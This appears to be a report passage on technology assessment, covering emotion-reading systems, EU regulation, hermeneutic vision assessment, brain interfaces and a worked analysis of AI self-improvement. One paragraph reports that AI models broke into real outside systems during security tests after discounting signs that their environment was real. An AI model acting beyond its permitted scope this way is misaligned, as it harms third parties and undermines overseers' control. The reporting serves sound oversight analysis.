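For the last phase, the same four authors chose a narrower subject, technology that captures a user's psychological and physiological state. Their study appeared in December 2012 in the final report of *Making Perfect Life* (Van Est, Stemerding and colleagues, 2012). It drew on a literature review, a workshop in Karlsruhe in July 2011 and another questionnaire.

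The technology is called "biocybernetic adaptation". Sensors measure signals from the user, such as blood pressure, brain waves, facial expression or tone of voice. A program infers a state from the data, such as boredom or stress, and the system immediately changes what it does. A teaching program might repeat an explanation, or a game might become easier. The system then measures the user's response. Most such systems were still prototypes, and the experts expected health care, care of the elderly and games to adopt them first.

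The inference is the weak point because one measurement can go with several mental states. Raised blood pressure, for example, may indicate harmful stress or an enjoyable challenge. One state can also produce several different measurements. If the program infers the wrong state, it also acts wrongly, and the user may not know that it has inferred anything. The experts agreed that computers could not read minds, but one developer pointed out that even a crude picture of somebody's mind could cause concern once other people had access to it.

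Opinions about privacy ranged from a philosopher's view that it was incompatible with computers to a developer's view that there was no urgent problem, because her teenage nieces and nephews did not worry about their data. The public was more concerned, and in Karlsruhe an outcry led researchers to abandon a trial of cameras meant to pick out potential hooligans at a football match.

Making Perfect Life made three main proposals. The first was that the EU revise its data protection law, because the old rules did not suit networks in which many companies handle the same person's data. The second was that designers build privacy, transparency and user control into the systems, with the suggestion that a machine should need the user's permission before it helps. The third was a body to watch the technology and give early warning of problems. Harder matters were mostly left as questions, such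 as whether a driver may overrule an assistance system, who may switch it off, and whether an insurer may charge drivers more if they switch it off.

### When is a new technology really new?

The final report offers politicians three options, depending on how far a development resembles something they already regulate:

- If it is similar, they can wait and see, because existing rules should cover it.
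- If it is perhaps similar, they should monitor it, fund research on its ethical, legal and social effects, and encourage public debate.
- If it is not similar, they should revise the rules or write new ones.

Van Est and colleagues applied this thinking to twenty uses of technology from all four fields. They judged existing regulation adequate for five, under pressure for six and inadequate for nine. Technology that reads users' states appears in all three groups. Doctors who use it on patients already work under strict rules, brain-controlled games put existing rules under pressure, and the rules for automatic surveillance were inadequate. Sorting by use avoids the trouble with the single European body that the enhancement study had proposed. However, the scheme has no test for similarity, so a company that wants to avoid regulation can claim that its product is similar to an older one.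 Van Est and colleagues concede that the decision is political.

STOA's *Making Perfect Life*, a two-page summary for politicians from December 2012, describes the project's purpose as early warning. Its main advice is to add "biopolitics" to bioethics. The researchers meant that debate and ethics research were no longer enough and that Parliament had to look at the regulations themselves.

The EU has since done so. Its AI Act of 2024 bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk and sets requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight, which were scheduled to take effect later. Anyone who uses such a system must generally inform the people exposed to it.

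This goes further than the ITAS researchers, who had asked whether teachers should see data on their pupils' emotions. The Act forbids inferring those emotions in most cases. Its duty to inform matches the researchers' demand for transparency, but it gives users no general right to switch a system off. Its definition of emotion also excludes physical states such as fatigue, so carmakers can go on detecting drowsy drivers, an application the researchers had discussed at length, without falling under these rules. The rules also do not cover a chatbot that guesses a user's mood from typed words, because the words are not biometric data. The researchers' broader category, which covered any system that adapts to the user's state, would have been harder to enforce but would have left fewer gaps.

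### The judgements of 2011 in 2026

*Making Perfect Life* was right to distrust dates, but its picture of AI research is out of date. In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP differs from VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result, which mathematicians had sought since the late 1970s, shows that a certain algebraic quantity is too hard to compute efficiently. It fulfills, decades late, Simon and Newell's prediction that a machine would prove an important new theorem, and the machines did it without the body that many researchers around 2010 thought essential to intelligence. Van Est and Stemerding were correct that the AI of their time was far more mundane than the visions, but the advice to treat modest assistance as the core of the field is now wrong. Whether the panel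 was right to doubt an intelligence explosion is still undecided, since a machine can prove a hard theorem without being able to improve its own design repeatedly.

The chapter's discussion of emotional attachment has held up best. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the American nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% of the teenagers it surveyed had used an AI companion at least once. These companions are mostly chatbots, which supports the research the authors cited on the power of language, although their own warnings were mainly about robots. The expert who expected machines to remain unconvincing for many years was wrong within about a decade. It is still unclear whether attachment to chatbots does lasting harm to children, a question the authors raised.

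On control, the evidence is mixed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment by the models. These incidents were much smaller than the large-scale loss of control that the AAAI panel thought unlikely, so that judgement also remains open. They do support the panel's call for research on verifying how complex systems behave, which the ITAS authors reported but left out of their own conclusions. Matthias's responsibility gap has also proved real, since the makers did not foresee what their systems would do. The EU has begun to close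 it through manufacturers' liability. Under a 2024 directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, software counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective.

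## Hermeneutic technology assessment, its critics, and its use on brain interfaces and AI, 2012 to 2026

Three months before the last report of *Making Perfect Life* appeared, Coenen and two ITAS colleagues argued that assessors should ask which motives and goals had produced visions of the future, since these were already steering research. In *Visions and Ethics in Current Discourse on Human Enhancement*, Ferrari, Coenen and Grunwald (2012) preferred this to working out the consequences of technologies that might never exist. Grunwald later called the approach hermeneutic, after the art of interpreting texts. It treats statements about the future as evidence about present hopes, fears and values.

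Their example was the years-long debate among ethicists over whether healthy adults should be free to take drugs that might improve their thinking. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the debate rested on the assumptions that many people already took such drugs, that the drugs worked and would soon work better, and that ethicists had to start early or fall behind the research.

The evidence for widespread use was poor. In a poll by the journal *Nature*, 20% of 1,400 respondents said they had taken prescription drugs non-medically to improve focus, concentration or memory, but it was unclear who had answered. A more careful German study of 1,035 pupils and 512 students found that 1.55% of the pupils and 0.78% of the students had ever used prescription stimulants in this way. A German health insurer surveyed 20,000 workers and reported that 1 to 2% used "doping" drugs at work. Some journalists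 reported this as up to two million Germans, although the survey had also counted antidepressants.

The evidence that the drugs worked was no better. A single dose of methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, moderately improved spatial memory in some studies. It made people more vigilant but worsened their control of attention. In one trial, people on modafinil overestimated how well they had done.

Ferrari and colleagues concluded that the "cognitive enhancer" was a vision and not an existing technology, so individual consumers had no decision to make. They argued that scholars should instead ask which political and economic decisions would be needed to create such drugs, and why people were so eager to discuss them. This goes too far, because a student with a pill in her hand does have a decision to make, and the drug may be addictive whether or not it improves her marks. Their argument is a good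 reason to stop debating superhuman memory as if it were imminent. But the existing pills still need to be assessed, and Ferrari and colleagues themselves complained that hardly anyone had studied the long-term effects.

### How this differs from forecasting

Grunwald (2014) explains in *Technikfolgenabschätzung als „Assessment“ von Debatten* why better data will not make forecasts about society reliable. The future depends on human decisions, and people may change their decisions because they have heard the forecast. Assessors therefore turned to scenarios in the 1990s, but scenarios fail when the range of possible futures is as wide as it was for Drexler's assembler.

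For such cases, Grunwald proposes studying the debate itself. In the early 2000s, for example, analysts gave extremely high figures for the future nanotechnology market. Grunwald would treat these figures as contributions to the debate, whereas a forecaster would try to correct them. He would ask what the analysts had assumed and why people wanted a number when no data existed.

Grunwald (2015), in *Die hermeneutische Erweiterung der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, compares the three approaches. The examples in the last column are added here for illustration.

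| Approach | View of the future | What the adviser supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | One future | Support for a particular decision | Pupil numbers in ten years |
| Scenarios | A limited range of sensible futures | Strategies that work across the range | National energy supply |
| Hermeneutic | No defensible limits | A clearer view of present motives and conflicts | Drexler's assembler |

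In practice, the analyst applies the first step of vision assessment to the whole debate, including contributions from scientists, companies, campaigners, politicians and the mass media. The analyst also asks what other meaning people could have given the same laboratory work, and why nobody did.

Suppose a parliamentary committee has to decide whether to fund robots for care homes. A forecast would estimate how many robots will be in use by 2040. A hermeneutic report would point out that the promoters treat the shortage of carers as a technical problem, show who gains from that description, and remind the committee that it could also reorganise the homes. The report would explain what the committee is being asked to believe, but would not tell it how to vote. Grunwald admits that this offers much less than a forecast promises. Hermeneutic assessment should make democratic debate more transparent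 and better informed, though he wrote in 2014 that nobody had systematically studied whether it does.

Grunwald also claims that where forecasts and scenarios fail, we can learn only about ourselves today from pictures of the future. This is too strong, because a vision nobody can test now may still turn out to be true. An assessor who has classified it as an expression of present hopes and fears may not notice later evidence for it. Assessors therefore need to repeat the sorting in the table from time to time, especially for AI.

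### From discussion paper to practical guide

In 2014 ITAS started a project to turn these ideas into a method that other researchers could use. A workshop in Karlsruhe in March 2016 led to a discussion paper, *Technikfolgenabschätzung von soziotechnischen Zukünften* (Lösch, Böhle and colleagues, 2016). Coenen was on the team that wrote and edited it, and Nordmann, the critic of speculative ethics, also signed it.

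Lösch and colleagues ask analysts to study both "society in futures" and "futures in society". The first means the present conditions that a picture of the future expresses, such as the belief that care homes will always lack staff. The second means what happens when people use the picture, for instance when a ministry moves money from nursing to robotics. Analysts need to study the effects to learn whether anybody acted on the picture, and the content to see what it left out. Lösch and colleagues also include unstated assumptions, such as the idea that cars will always dominate traffic.

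Lösch and colleagues also give up the claim that technology assessors are neutral observers. Clients increasingly ask assessors to judge visions and to help produce new ones, so their reports become part of the debate over those visions. Lösch and colleagues see this as a chance to criticise inflated expectations from the inside, but it is also a conflict of interest, because an institute that helps to write a vision will find it harder to call that vision empty.

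Seven ITAS-linked researchers, not including Coenen, developed the theory in a 2022 volume. In its introduction, Heil and colleagues draw on case studies of subjects such as smart grids and open workshops to derive four functions that visions perform in practice. Schneider and colleagues (2023) used these functions as the framework for a short guide. The guide came out of a second project, which Lösch led, and ITAS's *Socio-technical futures as socio-epistemic practices* lists Coenen in the project team. Lösch explained in ITAS's *"Vision Assessment" in practice* (2023) that researchers had repeatedly asked how to carry out a vision assessment without being specialists.

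The four functions are:

- **Translation:** the vision connects a present problem with a future solution.
- **Communication:** it gives people something to discuss, and includes some of them while leaving others out.
- **Coordination:** it leads people to act together, for example in a research programme.
- **Activation:** it makes the matter urgent and tells certain people to do something.

The guide has three steps. In the analysis, researchers describe how the vision performs each of these functions, using documents, interviews and observation. In the evaluation, they judge the vision by sustainability, democracy, plurality, plausibility and its connection to the present. In the design step, they look for alternatives and develop new visions with the people concerned. Researchers can stop after the analysis, but Schneider advises against starting the design step before finishing the analysis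 and evaluation.

Grunwald's original third step was to advise politicians and the public. Design is more ambitious, and returns to an aim of the 2000 book, in which Grin and Grunwald already wanted to construct visions. Schneider had reason to be careful about this, since in 2017 he and Martin Sand had voiced the same doubts as Lösch about steering technology with guiding images. The guide suggests using citizens' juries, workshops and utopian literature to design visions, but it includes no test of whether a new vision has changed anything.

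### Is there such a thing as a future technology?

Karafyllis had attacked the method in 2009, before most of this work. She objected that the phrase "future technology" assumes people will want the technology. In practice, she argued, scholars helped to make nanotechnology look real by writing about it, although few newspapers put it on the front page and most of the scientists concerned did not call themselves nanotechnologists. Karafyllis mentions the founding of the journal *NanoEthics* in 2007 as part of this activity, and Coenen became the journal's editor-in-chief in 2013.

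She also thinks that the method depends heavily on "pop science", a mixture of research and popular writing. Assessors analyse the press and interview experts, but journalists and scientists both have something to promote. The assessor then combines their values into a picture of what society wants without stating any values of their own. An author of scenarios, by contrast, can at least be held responsible for them.

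Her best example is a 2006 study in which Anne Krendl and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 students while they looked at photographs of people who were obese, transsexual, heavily pierced or unattractive. The researchers wanted to see how the brain controls disgust towards stigmatised groups, but they had decided beforehand which groups were stigmatised. Karafyllis doubts that interviews and press reviews would uncover a value judgement built into an experiment like this.

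The hermeneutic approach addresses part of her criticism. Grunwald no longer has to assume that a technology has a future, since he asks how a laboratory result came to be treated as a technology with a future. Ferrari and colleagues also took up her proposal to find out who sets the agenda and who pays for it. Schneider's guide states its criteria and adds observation and the study of actual devices to press analysis, which could in principle expose choices like Krendl's.

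In *Visioneering Socio-Technical Innovations*, Sand and Schneider (2017) study Kurzweil's popular science book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) without trusting it. They find factual mistakes in it and a constant confusion of computation, intelligence and consciousness. Yet eminent philosophers reviewed it, and it contributed to a public debate about AI. Sand and Schneider call Kurzweil a "visioneer", a word the historian Patrick McCray coined for people who develop a sweeping technological vision, do research to advance it and promote it to the public and politicians. They argue that influence matters more than accuracy for a visioneer.

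But accuracy still matters, as Sand and Schneider's own example shows. They wrote in 2017 that many of Kurzweil's predictions had failed, which was fair at the time. Kurzweil had also long expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took one model for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. A longer and stricter test might give a different result, but a reader who had dismissed Kurzweil's book as advertising would have been badly prepared for this one.

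No one has answered Karafyllis's point that assessors who study a vision amplify it by giving it attention. She reminds ethicists that they can turn down the funding, but none of the method texts explains when assessors should refuse to study a vision.

### Whose future gets assessed

Sand (2019), who had co-signed the 2016 paper, raises a related objection in *On "not having a future"*. He observes that technology assessors have spent much of their time on the visions of a small group of well-off, highly educated men from the Northern Hemisphere. His example, taken from McCray, is a meeting at a Los Angeles museum in August 1977, where the physicist Gerard O'Neill presented his plans for space colonies to about a thousand enthusiasts. Outside, laid-off workers carried signs reading "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space".

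Sand thinks the workers had a vision of the future, even though they had no model of a space station to show. They wanted a future in which work came before space travel, and such a wish can be as powerful as a technological plan. When the city of Stuttgart rebuilt its railway station, up to 100,000 people joined the protests, many of them to save trees. The workers in Los Angeles lacked a stage and an audience of decision-makers.

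It is reasonable for assessors to study powerful people because they shape technology, but this justification becomes circular if the assessors' attention adds to that power. The later method texts handle this problem better. Heil and colleagues acknowledge that business associations, consultants and politicians can spread their visions far more easily than civic groups, and they want to make the debate more democratic. Schneider tells analysts to ask who is missing from a discussion and how to support them.

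Even so, a study that begins with O'Neill's colonies will cover the workers only as people missing from his discussion. It would have to begin with unemployment to address the workers' own concerns. Karafyllis similarly asks assessors to start from people's present needs. Sand adds that nobody should have to produce a high-tech vision for their views to count, and that some people are content to leave the future to experts. More visions also don't by themselves give anybody more influence.

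### Brain interfaces

Coenen continued his work on the human body in FUTUREBODY, a research project on neurotechnology that he co-coordinated from 2017 to 2022. Neurotechnology is a harder case for the hermeneutic approach than the drugs of 2012, because some of the devices work. A brain-computer interface records brain signals, which a program translates into commands. In *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting* (2021), Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a paralysed man typed 90 characters a minute by imagining writing by hand.

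Ordinary assessment can handle such a device because researchers can measure its speed, its errors and the risks of surgery. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has also spoken of a "symbiosis" between humans and AI. No trial has tested that, and a hermeneutic analyst would ask why merging with machines appeals to people who fear being overtaken by them, and what the idea does for Neuralink's investors. The device and the idea of symbiosis belong in one report, provided it does not treat the device's success as evidence for symbiosis. Ferrari and colleagues had warned of this when they wrote that drugs, cosmetic surgery and brain interfaces raise very different questions, though all are called enhancement.

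### A worked example: AI that improves itself

The following assessment is this report's own illustration, not the work of Coenen or ITAS. It applies Schneider's three steps to the idea that AI will help build better AI, which will then help build still better AI. The 2011 ITAS chapter classed this chain reaction as a "quasi-religious" vision. By autumn 2026, proposed legislation addressed it.

The analysis starts with translation, in this case of the phrase "self-improvement". In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains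 (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). These statements conflict less than they seem to, because "self-improvement" can mean anything from a useful programming assistant to a machine that does research alone, and people can agree that it is happening while meaning different things.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the vision as a reason to act, which is activation in Schneider's sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law with outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Coordination had begun in September, when the heads of rival companies backed his call for a slowdown. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan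 "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules for their own benefit.

The communication is narrow, since its main speakers run AI companies or advise the president and the public appears mostly in surveys. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults held that view.

The evaluation has to begin with plausibility, because this vision, unlike Drexler's assembler, can be checked against measurements. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Together with DeepMind's figures, these results support the claim that AI does much of the work but count against the claim that it could already continue alone. They do not show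 how long this limitation will last, since newer models may do better.

On democracy, Sacks's accusation is worth checking. Having an interest in a rule does not make the reasons for it false, and Amodei's waiting period would also delay Anthropic. A legislature should look at who would pay for the testing, whether smaller companies could afford it, and who would choose the testers. Sacks also has an interest, as a venture capitalist in an administration that favours light regulation. Plurality is weak on both sides, because they argue mostly about how fast a few companies should move. Assessing sustainability would require figures on the energy these companies use for additional training, which the two sides hardly discuss.

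For the design step, the most useful alternative would be a shared measurement, in which laboratories give the same research tasks to teams with and without AI and publish the difference every few months. Legislators could then tie the waiting period to the results, extending it if AI began to speed up research sharply and letting it lapse if not. They would need outside testers, because a company could avoid a longer wait by reporting a small effect. Following Sand, a separate group from outside the industry should start with its own concerns, such as work or schooling, and decide whether faster AI research would help with any of them.
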